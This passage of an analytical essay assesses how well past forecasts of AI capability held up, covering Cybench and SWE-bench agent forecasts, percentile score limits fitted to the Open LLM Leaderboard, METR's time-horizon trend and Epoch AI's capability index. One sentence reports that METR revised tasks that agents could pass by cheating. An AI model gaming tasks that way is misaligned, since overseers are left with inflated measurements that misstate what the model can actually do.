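The intervals were also lopsided. On Cybench, the interval began 8 months before the central estimate and ended 28 months after it. Pimpale and colleagues took this as a sign of greater uncertainty about delays than about early success, but part of the asymmetry would arise even if the slope of the trend were equally uncertain in both directions. For example, if agents need 100 more Elo points to reach a threshold and gain 100 points a year, the wait is one year. If the true trend is 50 points a year slower, the wait doubles to two years, but if it is 50 points a year faster, the wait shrinks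 only to eight months.

The Cybench forecast failed on the early side, where its uncertainty range was short. That side matters most for safeguards, because an early arrival harms a developer more than a late one if protection must be in place before a model can hack reliably. The forecast could include only trends as fast as those the resampled models produced, and those models came almost entirely from 2024 and earlier.

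There is some evidence that the trend later steepened. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a version of Epoch AI's capability index to combine hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model. It fitted one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the recent ones. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two groups.

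Anthropic also reran the analysis for each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. This guards against hindsight, which affects many claims about acceleration. The estimate has large error bars because the trend rests on few models and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest one. A bend in April 2026 came too late to explain the misses at the end of 2025, but it shows how a line that had fitted well for years could start to give dates that were too late.

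### The warning about reasoning models

Pimpale and colleagues warned that training models to reason at length before answering, an approach introduced by OpenAI's o1, might lead to faster progress than even their high-elicitation forecasts implied. Almost all the models used to fit the forecasts owed their progress mainly to pre-training. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary from the organisation where three of the four researchers worked, adds that some of them thought the estimates too conservative.

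The warning was right about the direction of the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast was too high in January 2026 despite a year of rapid progress in reasoning models. It may have been too high because public agents for this benchmark were already heavily tuned in 2024, so the fitted curve included gains from tuning that developers could not fully repeat in 2025.

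The available data gave little indication of the effect's size. With the simple agent, o1, the best reasoning model of the time, solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified. That was only one percentage point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although o1's Elo rating was 51 points higher, so o1 did slightly worse as an agent than its rating suggested. Anyone who wanted to add a reasoning term to the formula would have had only one or two models to estimate it from.

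It is also unclear how much of the later progress came from longer reasoning. Apollo Research mentioned more computation when a model answers together with reinforcement learning on agent tasks, in which a model practises the tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic ran its April 2026 Cybench tests with extended thinking turned off, although the models could use a separate tool to write down their thoughts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview still solved every task on every attempt. Longer reasoning may have helped to train these models, but they did not need extended thinking to saturate the benchmark.

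The warning is hard to use because it gives no number. A reader who had taken it seriously and raised both high-elicitation forecasts by 10 pp would have predicted 97% on SWE-bench Verified and 76% on Cybench. This would have reduced the error on Cybench from 16 to 6 pp but increased the error on SWE-bench Verified from 6 to 16 pp, leaving the average error at 11 pp. The change would not have helped a team that cared equally about errors in both directions, but it would still have been better for a safety team, because it more than halves the largest underestimate and Cybench measures hacking.

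## Upper score limits fitted to earlier open-weight models

A safety team that worries more about underestimates than overestimates can forecast an upper limit instead of a central score. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published such limits for open-weight models and counted how many later models exceeded them. They had thousands of scores, so they could measure coverage directly, whereas the intervals in the agent forecasts for January 2026 could be checked on only three dates.

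### A limit that 98% of models stay below

For each amount of training compute, the limit is the score that 98% of models should stay below. Compute here means the compute used to pre-train the base model, the general model that other developers adapt. Every fine-tuned version of Llama-2 7B (one trained further, for example to follow instructions) therefore counts as having the same compute, however well the further training went. The limit estimates what a competent developer can achieve with that compute, while an average score would mix the good versions with the bad ones.

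The scores come from the second Open LLM Leaderboard and cover the same six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used in their backtest. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, ran the leaderboard from June 2024 and tested every model in the same way. Anyone could submit a model, and many people submitted variations on a popular base model. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says some entries on the first leaderboard had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging (combining the weights of several models). Of the second leaderboard's 4,576 entries, 3,663 had the parameter and token counts needed to estimate compute.

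A limit based on the best model at each level of compute would be unreliable. Benchmaxx, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The next best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that several independent developers usually reproduce a real advance, while an isolated high score may come from leaked test questions. The best score also tends to rise simply because more people try.

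A 98% limit also depends on who releases models. Suppose 1,000 models use the same amount of compute and 20 of them score above 60%, so the limit is 60%. If hobbyists then add 1,000 weaker models, those 20 make up only 1%, and the limit falls to roughly the score of the 40th-best model, although the best models are as good as before.

### Fitting a curve near the top of the data

The limit is a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimated its floor, ceiling, position and steepness from the data and did not allow the curve to fall as compute grows.

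The researchers fitted the curve by minimising pinball loss for the 98% quantile, which puts it near the top of the models' scores, whereas minimising squared errors would put it through the middle. A model above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss for each point of distance, and a model below it adds 0.02. Suppose 3 of 100 models lie above the curve. Raising it by one point reduces the loss from those models by 3 × 0.98 = 2.94 and increases the loss from the rest by 97 × 0.02 = 1.94, so the fit moves up. Once only two models lie above it, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96, and the curve stays where it is.

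Pinball loss has a sharp corner where a model lies exactly on the curve, and the researchers rounded it off to make the fitting numerically stable. As a result, a model two percentage points below the curve, which should pull the curve down slightly, instead pushes it up about a quarter as hard as a model far above the curve does. The rounding probably helps explain why the limits were too high even for the models used in the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* recalculated the study's results from its published scores with independently written code, and found that the limits' average coverage of those models ranged from 98.6% on MATH Level 5 to 99.9% on GPQA.

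The next table shows the limits at 10²⁴ FLOP from a single fit to all 3,663 models, regardless of date. The medians come from the reproduction, which fitted the same curve to the 50% quantile.

| Benchmark | Median model | 98% limit |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 54% | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 55% | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | 21% | 54% |
| MuSR | 42% | 53% |
| GPQA | 31% | 42% |

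The gap is widest on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, at 33 and 29 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that post-training raises scores most on these same two benchmarks.

### Testing each limit on the next quarter

The backtest had four periods. The first ran from 2022 to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. Fitting on each of the first three periods and testing on the next gave three tests.

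The table shows coverage minus 98%, in percentage points, as the reproduction calculated it. A negative number means that too many new models scored above the limit.

| Benchmark | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| GPQA | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| MuSR | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
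| MATH Level 5 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −3.1 |
| IFEval | −6.7 | −0.8 | +1.9 |

Across the three tests combined, fewer than 1% of the later models scored above the limit on each of the first four benchmarks. On MATH Level 5, 4.8% did, and the limit was too low in every test. The evidence that the limit moved is weaker for IFEval because it comes almost entirely from the first test. By early 2025, hardly any new model exceeded the IFEval limit.

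To check whether time explained the difference in average coverage error between the two groups of benchmarks, the reproduction randomly shuffled the models among the periods and repeated the tests. The difference shrank from 3.9 to 0.9 percentage points. If the sigmoid had simply fitted mathematics badly, the difference should have stayed about the same.

The number of models overstates how much independent evidence the tests contain. Among the base models with at least ten entries in the first period, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accounted for 299 of the 436 entries. Versions of the same base share its strengths and weaknesses and have the same value on the compute axis. A test that treats them as independent will therefore overstate the statistical significance of its results. Even so, the error on MATH Level 5 had the same sign all three times, which is notable.

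Zhang and colleagues also found that the largest deviations were in a few groups of models with medium to high compute. An average over all models would therefore understate the error for a forecaster interested mainly in the larger ones.

### How a small coverage error can double the exceptions

With a 98% limit, an error of two percentage points can double the number of models above the limit. If only 96% of new models stay below it, a planner who expected 20 exceptions among 1,000 new models would find 40. The same error on a median would change the share above it from 50% to 52%, which would rarely affect a decision.

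The misses were substantial relative to the intended share of models above each limit. On MATH Level 5, 4.8% of later models scored above the limit, about 2.4 times the intended share. In the first IFEval test, 8.7% of the models did, more than four times the intended share.

Coverage can exceed its target by at most two points, because it cannot go above 100%. Zhang and colleagues report errors below 2% on four of the six benchmarks, but on all four, coverage was above target on average, so the errors could not have been much larger. These results are good evidence that few models scored above the limits, but poor evidence that the limits were close to the scores that strong models reached.

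The same problem affects the study's overall measure of calibration. The researchers grouped models with similar compute, measured how far each group's coverage was from 98%, and averaged the results over benchmarks and tests. They compared the sigmoid with a single constant that ignores compute, a separate constant for each compute group, and a more flexible rising curve. All figures are in percentage points.

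| Type of limit | Coverage error on fitted models | Coverage error on next period | Pinball loss on next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single constant | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.62 |
| Constant for each group | 1.7 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| Flexible curve | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.49 |

The separate constants had the lowest coverage error on the fitted models, but their error rose by more than a point in the next period, while the sigmoid's rose by less than half a point. Knowing a model's compute clearly helped, since the sigmoid's error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the single constant.

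However, a useless forecast that set a limit of 100% on every benchmark would have had a lower coverage error than any of them. Its coverage would be 100% in every group, so its error would be 2.0 points. But pinball loss also penalizes a limit for being too high. If the models score 40% on average, a limit of 100% is 60 points too high on average and has a loss of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points, more than twice the sigmoid's.

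### The moving limit on mathematics

Zhang and colleagues also fitted limits that depend on a model's size and release date:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θx g(t)

Here q is the limit, x is the logarithm of the number of parameters and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The term g(t) switches from 0 to 1 late in the data, so both the level of the limit and the effect of size can change. The fit used scores from the leaderboard and from newer models that the researchers had tested themselves.

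For models with 13 billion parameters, the limit on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more heavily, it rose from 15% to 52%. Expressed as odds, the limit rose about 500-fold on MATH Level 5 and about sixfold on MMLU-Pro. A forecast that treated the early MATH Level 5 limit as fixed would have been 91 percentage points too low by the latest date.

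Yet coverage errors on the same benchmark were only one to five points in the quarterly tests. One reason is that each test started from a newly fitted limit, so it measured only the movement since the previous period. Another is that coverage depends only on how many models exceed the limit, so a model that beats it by 40 points counts the same as one that beats it by 1.

Some of the 91-point rise comes from greater compute, because developers now train models of a given size on much more text. Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained the similarly sized Qwen2.5 14B on about 18 trillion. Training on more text would raise a limit based on size even if the limit for a given amount of compute did not change. But it cannot explain the results of the quarterly tests, because those tests used limits based on compute.

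Leaked test questions are another possible cause. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and Hugging Face had replaced its first set of benchmarks partly because some newer models showed signs of training on them. To check for leakage in mathematics, Zhang and colleagues compared scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, with scores on AIME 2025, a contest whose questions appeared in February 2025. Later models that had trained on the contest questions should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would suggest.

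Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, those released after the AIME contest had about 1.8 times the odds of success on it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), but modest leakage remains possible. The comparison also provides little evidence about leakage of MATH Level 5, whose questions were available before any of these models existed.

### Why the other limits may have stayed still

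One explanation for the split between the benchmarks is the format of the tests. BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro have fixed answer choices, according to Hugging Face's documentation for the leaderboard. The testing software compares the probabilities a model gives to those choices, so the model cannot work through the problem in writing first. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the model writes its own response. Training that improves written reasoning or instruction following can therefore raise scores directly on these two benchmarks much more easily than on the other four.

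Qwen's developers report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 74% on MMLU-Pro. That is 22 points above the late limit of 52% for 13-billion-parameter models. The two figures come from different test set-ups with the same questions, so the model did not break the limit as the study defined it. But a safety team that read 52% as the most a 13-billion-parameter model could achieve would have been badly wrong.

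Scores on some benchmarks also changed little. When Hugging Face launched the new leaderboard, it noted that most models scored close to 25% on GPQA, the score expected from guessing, and that few did better than chance on MuSR. An upper limit is more likely to hold if nearly all models keep scoring near chance.

The conclusion also depended on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, GSM8K and TruthfulQA showed large gains between the first two periods. By the third, all the benchmarks had levelled off, and only MMLU still showed a clear benefit from compute. Four of the six benchmarks on the second leaderboard had stable limits, but that share may not hold for another set of tests.

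### The test on models up to March 2026

The leaderboard closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 models that had never appeared on it, released between April 2024 and March 2026. Most were popular models on Hugging Face, and the researchers added recent releases from established developers, including OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Nemotron models from Nvidia.

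The leaderboard limits stayed above the best new scores on nearly every benchmark. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where several high-compute models scored well above the limit, while low-compute models showed little systematic improvement. This was a harder test than the quarterly ones because the lead time for the newest models was about a year.

Many of the 2,400 models were easier tests of the limits, however. Some came out before the leaderboard closed, so they tested whether the limits applied outside the sample but not whether the limits held over time. Many were also new versions of old bases such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. According to Hugging Face, the subset of the released data limited to models on new bases has 565 entries, slightly less than a quarter of the total.

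If a 98% limit is well calibrated, about 48 of 2,400 models should score above it on each benchmark, so a limit that none of them exceeds is probably too high. A safety team may welcome that caution, but such limits are further evidence that the intended 98% coverage was closer to 100% outside mathematics.

### Larger models, longer lead times and the frontier

The quarterly tests covered only models within the fitted range of compute. The leaderboard data end at about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Above that point, the limit depends on a ceiling inferred from smaller models. If few models have come near that ceiling, small differences in the data can change the estimate of it considerably.

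The forecasts also looked only about three months ahead. Errors of one to five points over that period do not show how large the errors would be after two years, since the limit might keep moving, stop or speed up. Frequent refitting would reduce the problem, and Zhang and colleagues developed an algorithm that reduces the testing this requires. It selects models that cover the range of compute and reduce uncertainty about the curve. It came close to the limits fitted to all the models with about 20% of the testing, measured by parameter count, and with only 5% on GPQA and MuSR. The algorithm does not extend the forecast, because someone must still wait for new models and test them.

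Most of the models were far from the frontier. In the first quarter of 2025, the only base model with more than 14 billion parameters and at least ten entries was Llama 2 70B, from 2023. A limit that 98% of such models stay below describes what the open community usually achieves, but a leading developer has better data and far more money for post-training, and aims to exceed that limit. Post-training can also use a lot of compute, which the study's compute measure leaves out.

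Zhang and colleagues also fitted limits to closed frontier models, using data from Epoch AI, but they did not test those limits on later releases. The sigmoid fitted scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, about as well as a more flexible curve did. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME contest did not rise with training compute, so a developer's planned compute would not have helped predict the next model's score on either test.

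## METR's time-horizon trend against the models of 2025 and 2026

METR's time-horizon trend can now be tested against 20 months of later releases, unlike the limits that Zhang and colleagues fitted to closed frontier models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) based the seven-month doubling time on 13 frontier models, the best of which, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. They added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. By extending the trend, they estimated that models would reach a one-month time horizon (167 hours of work) between late 2028 and early 2031, though they called this a naive extrapolation and warned that the growth rate could change.

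### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times skilled people on most of its tasks. In the original suite, these ranged from steps of a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, to software projects of about 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

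p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, so a constant slope means a constant doubling time.

In the original study, 80% time horizons were also about a fifth as long as 50% ones. Under the formula, each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about 45%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

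These percentages are averages over tasks that differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in the original suite. METR found that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A time-horizon estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks of a given length are in the suite.

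### The two trends after 20 months

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The table starts from a one-hour time horizon in March 2025 and projects it forward at both the long-run rate and a faster rate of one doubling every four months.

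| Forecast | Time horizon in November 2026 | Compared with 27 hours | Date it reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 27 times too low | Never |
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | 3.7 times too low | December 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 32 hours | 1.2 times too high | October 2026 |

The seven-month trend was much better than a forecast of no change, but it predicted fewer than three doublings when there were almost five, so its predicted date for reaching the observed time horizon was about 13 months too late. The four-month trend's date was only about one month too early.

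However, Kwa and colleagues had offered the faster trend as a possibility, not as their main forecast. Their later revision, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a doubling time of 143 days (4.7 months) for the models of 2024. At that rate, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about 19 hours by November 2026. The revision also includes OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025 and lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). A reader could therefore have seen early signs of faster growth, but had few models from which to estimate the new rate.

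Later growth was faster than the paper's uncertainty interval allowed. The revised paper puts the long-run doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At the rates in that interval, a one-hour time horizon would grow to between about 6 and 13 hours in 20 months. METR later measured 27 hours, twice the upper figure. Like the intervals for the agent forecasts, this one came from resampling past data and did not account for a change of pace.

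The forecast for month-long tasks is still unresolved. A rise from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in about September 2027, and at the old rate they would reach it by about June 2028. The date would fall inside the original interval, which begins in late 2028, only if the doubling time lengthened to more than eight months. The revised paper's interval is slightly wider, from mid-2028 to mid-2031, so a return to the old rate would put the date near its start.

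### Faster models or different tasks

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, one hour would grow to 47 hours over 20 months, not 27. A fitted trend need not pass through its first and last points, which could explain some of the difference, but METR had also changed its tasks between the two measurements. METR published results for both versions of its task suite when it made an earlier change in January 2026, and they show how much such a change can affect measured time horizons.

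In that revision, METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could pass by cheating. It then remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling times in days.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
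| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth because the new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The increase for GPT-5 alone equals more than four months of progress at the long-run rate. METR also switched to new testing software but found this had little effect. It concluded that the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

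Most of the speed-up in the table does not come from the new tasks. On the old suite alone, growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as growth since 2019, while switching to the new suite raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by only 26%. The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain because METR gave no intervals for the doubling times since 2024, and analysts singled out that year after seeing the data.

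Part of the apparent speed-up may also come from the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, rather than assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with a much smaller improvement than it would need to rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

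GPT-4's time horizon was in that flat range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it by early 2025. Some of the fast growth between them may therefore reflect tasks that differ in length but little in difficulty. This does not explain the rise from one hour to 27 hours, because Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty above 30 minutes. Their data ended in May 2026, so they could not check METR's newest tasks.

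### How precisely METR knew the outcomes

The estimates became less precise as models approached the limits of the suite. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range.

A small error in the success rate on long tasks has a large effect on the time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at half of the 12-hour tasks, which gives it a time horizon of 12 hours. If its true success rate on such tasks is 65%, the slope derived above puts its time horizon at about 25 hours. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If those tasks are independent and a model either always passes or always fails each one, chance alone could shift a success rate near 50% by up to 18 percentage points either way in 95% of cases.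 METR had measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published estimates, so a forecaster's score could have changed between February and March without any new model coming out. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

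Errors of this size make it hard to calculate a growth rate over a short period. From 320 minutes in November 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, the time horizon doubled about every five months. The doubling time is 3.7 months if calculated from the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, and more than ten months if calculated from the top. This range does not include the uncertainty in the 27-hour figure or the effect of the new tasks.

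The long-run trend is more certain than any single estimate. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises the estimates for all of them. If every estimate is double the true value, the trend line on a logarithmic scale moves up but its slope stays the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested whether the trend holds up when the human completion times contain errors. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and leaves out failed human attempts. Including those attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, and assuming a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

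The slope could still understate growth if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Two forecasters and two surprises

In August 2025, after GPT-5's release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had earlier seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he had thought this might bring the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. That would have required three doublings in about five months.

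GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time had been about 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer period. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, perhaps by 50%, but without the large jumps he had considered possible. His figure for 2024 is noticeably longer than the 143 days in METR's revised paper, which suggests that growth rates over a single year depend heavily on the choice of models and dates.

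The January revision complicates his conclusion a little. It raised GPT-5's time horizon to 214 minutes, still less than half of the eight hours, but the interval ran from 117 to 480 minutes, so its upper end was exactly eight hours. The data made such fast progress unlikely but did not firmly exclude it.

Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, she forecast the record 50% time horizon for the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. She set her median above the trend because growth might have sped up.

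The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came a few weeks later. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December. She now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite, if METR could still measure it.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was the same as the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, although correlated errors make comparing the two models more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. She also pointed out that, of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the new model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Outside the suite, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

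METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March forecast. With a few weeks of the year left, the January forecast, which she had abandoned as much too conservative, looked better than the March one.

The change of tasks makes that verdict doubtful. If the record time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 75 hours by November. Even starting from the bottom of the February interval, it would have reached 33 hours. Joining the two series gives a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice the one METR reported, and so suggests a slowdown that does not appear in METR's own trend. The new tasks are probably harder for AI than the old ones of the same length, in which case the same models might have scored well above 27 hours on a longer version of the old suite.

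Cotra's January percentiles also show why such forecasts can be hard to score. Two of the three were above 16 hours, where the task suite in use at the time could not give reliable results. Testing whether a model had passed 24 or 40 hours would have required new tasks, and the result would have depended partly on how difficult those tasks were.

### Curves that agree on the past

Very different curves can also fit imprecise measurements. METR compared several on its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected an S-curve because its early part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues still fitted an S-curve, with the result described earlier.

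By January 2026, the exponential fit the whole period slightly less well than before, as expected if growth had sped up. This makes faster-than-exponential growth more plausible. In the invented example below, all three curves start at one hour in March 2025 and reach 27 hours in November 2026. On the first curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Curve | January 2026 | November 2026 | November 2027 | Reaches one month of work |
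|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening doubling time | 4.2 hours | 27 hours | 700 hours | July 2027 |
| Exponential | 5.2 hours | 27 hours | 195 hours | October 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 5.8 hours | 27 hours | 76 hours | Never |

The three values for January 2026 all lie well inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from 2.8 to 12 hours, so the best measurement available at the time could not have distinguished them. The forecasts meet at 27 hours, and a year later the highest is about nine times the lowest.

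*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, included a curve of the first kind. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter read the curve as forecasting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter considered strong evidence against the curve. Reaching four hours by December would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. At the turn of the year, the record 50% time horizon was only about five hours, and 80% time horizons are several times shorter, so the forecast was not met.

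That was a clear miss for one set of parameters, but weaker evidence against the general idea that doubling times shorten, because a curve of the same shape with a slower start would have passed close to GPT-5's score. METR's later estimates of the doubling time were shorter than its earlier ones, though a single change from one steady rate to a faster one would produce the same pattern over so few years.

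### Epoch AI's capability index

A measure that relies less on one set of tasks offers a partial check on both the speed-up and the level. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks by a method that researchers first developed for human exams, called item response theory. It gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness a, and estimates them all together so that this formula comes as close as possible to the observed scores:

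score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

The method can compare models that have no useful test in common. In an invented example with a steepness of 1, model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, which we can set at 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. The first score puts B's ability at 2, and the second puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 4. The formula predicts that A would score 2% on the hard benchmark and C would score 98% on the easy one. Neither benchmark separates A and C well, but B's scores on both put A and C on the same scale.

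New benchmarks can extend the index after scores on old ones reach their ceiling. But, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the index's units have no meaning outside it, while a time horizon is measured in hours of human work.

The index supports the finding that progress became faster, at least for one developer. METR had access to internal data when it examined Anthropic's models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the models had been improving about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

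In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning because developers can check answers automatically. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models cannot use external tools on it, and Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration. The trend in METR's mostly checkable software tasks may therefore be weak evidence about progress in other kinds of work.

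Forecasters have also used the index to predict time horizons that METR had not yet measured. They estimate the relationship between index score and time horizon from models that have both, then apply it to a newer model's index score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours this way for the best models on 1 September 2026.

Less than three months later, METR's record was almost the same number, but for a 50% success rate. If 80% time horizons were still about a fifth as long as 50% time horizons, that record corresponds to an 80% time horizon of between five and six hours. The prediction would then be about five times too high, or more than eight months too early at METR's current doubling time. This comparison is rough because both the ratio of one fifth and the link to the index come from the older tasks.

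The size of the miss is not very surprising, because METR had no reliable measurements above 16 hours and the prediction extended the line well beyond its data. If the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length, part of the error also comes from the change of task suite. The index seems more useful for judging whether progress has sped up than for predicting a particular number of hours.

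### Shorter time horizons on companies' own work

Naam mainly objects that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He compared time horizons predicted from the index with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September, the ratios were 133 and 177, which implies internal 80% time horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

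Part of this gap comes from the prediction rather than METR's measurements. Replacing the predicted 26.7 hours with the five or six hours suggested by METR's November result reduces the ratio from 133 to about 27, which is still very large.

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% time horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

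These figures do not clearly show slower growth. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, so the odds of success rose almost threefold in seven months. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did in METR's original suite, that rise is equivalent to the time horizon doubling about every four months. Naam used a different period and an 80% success rate, and staff may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, so neither calculation establishes whether growth slowed.

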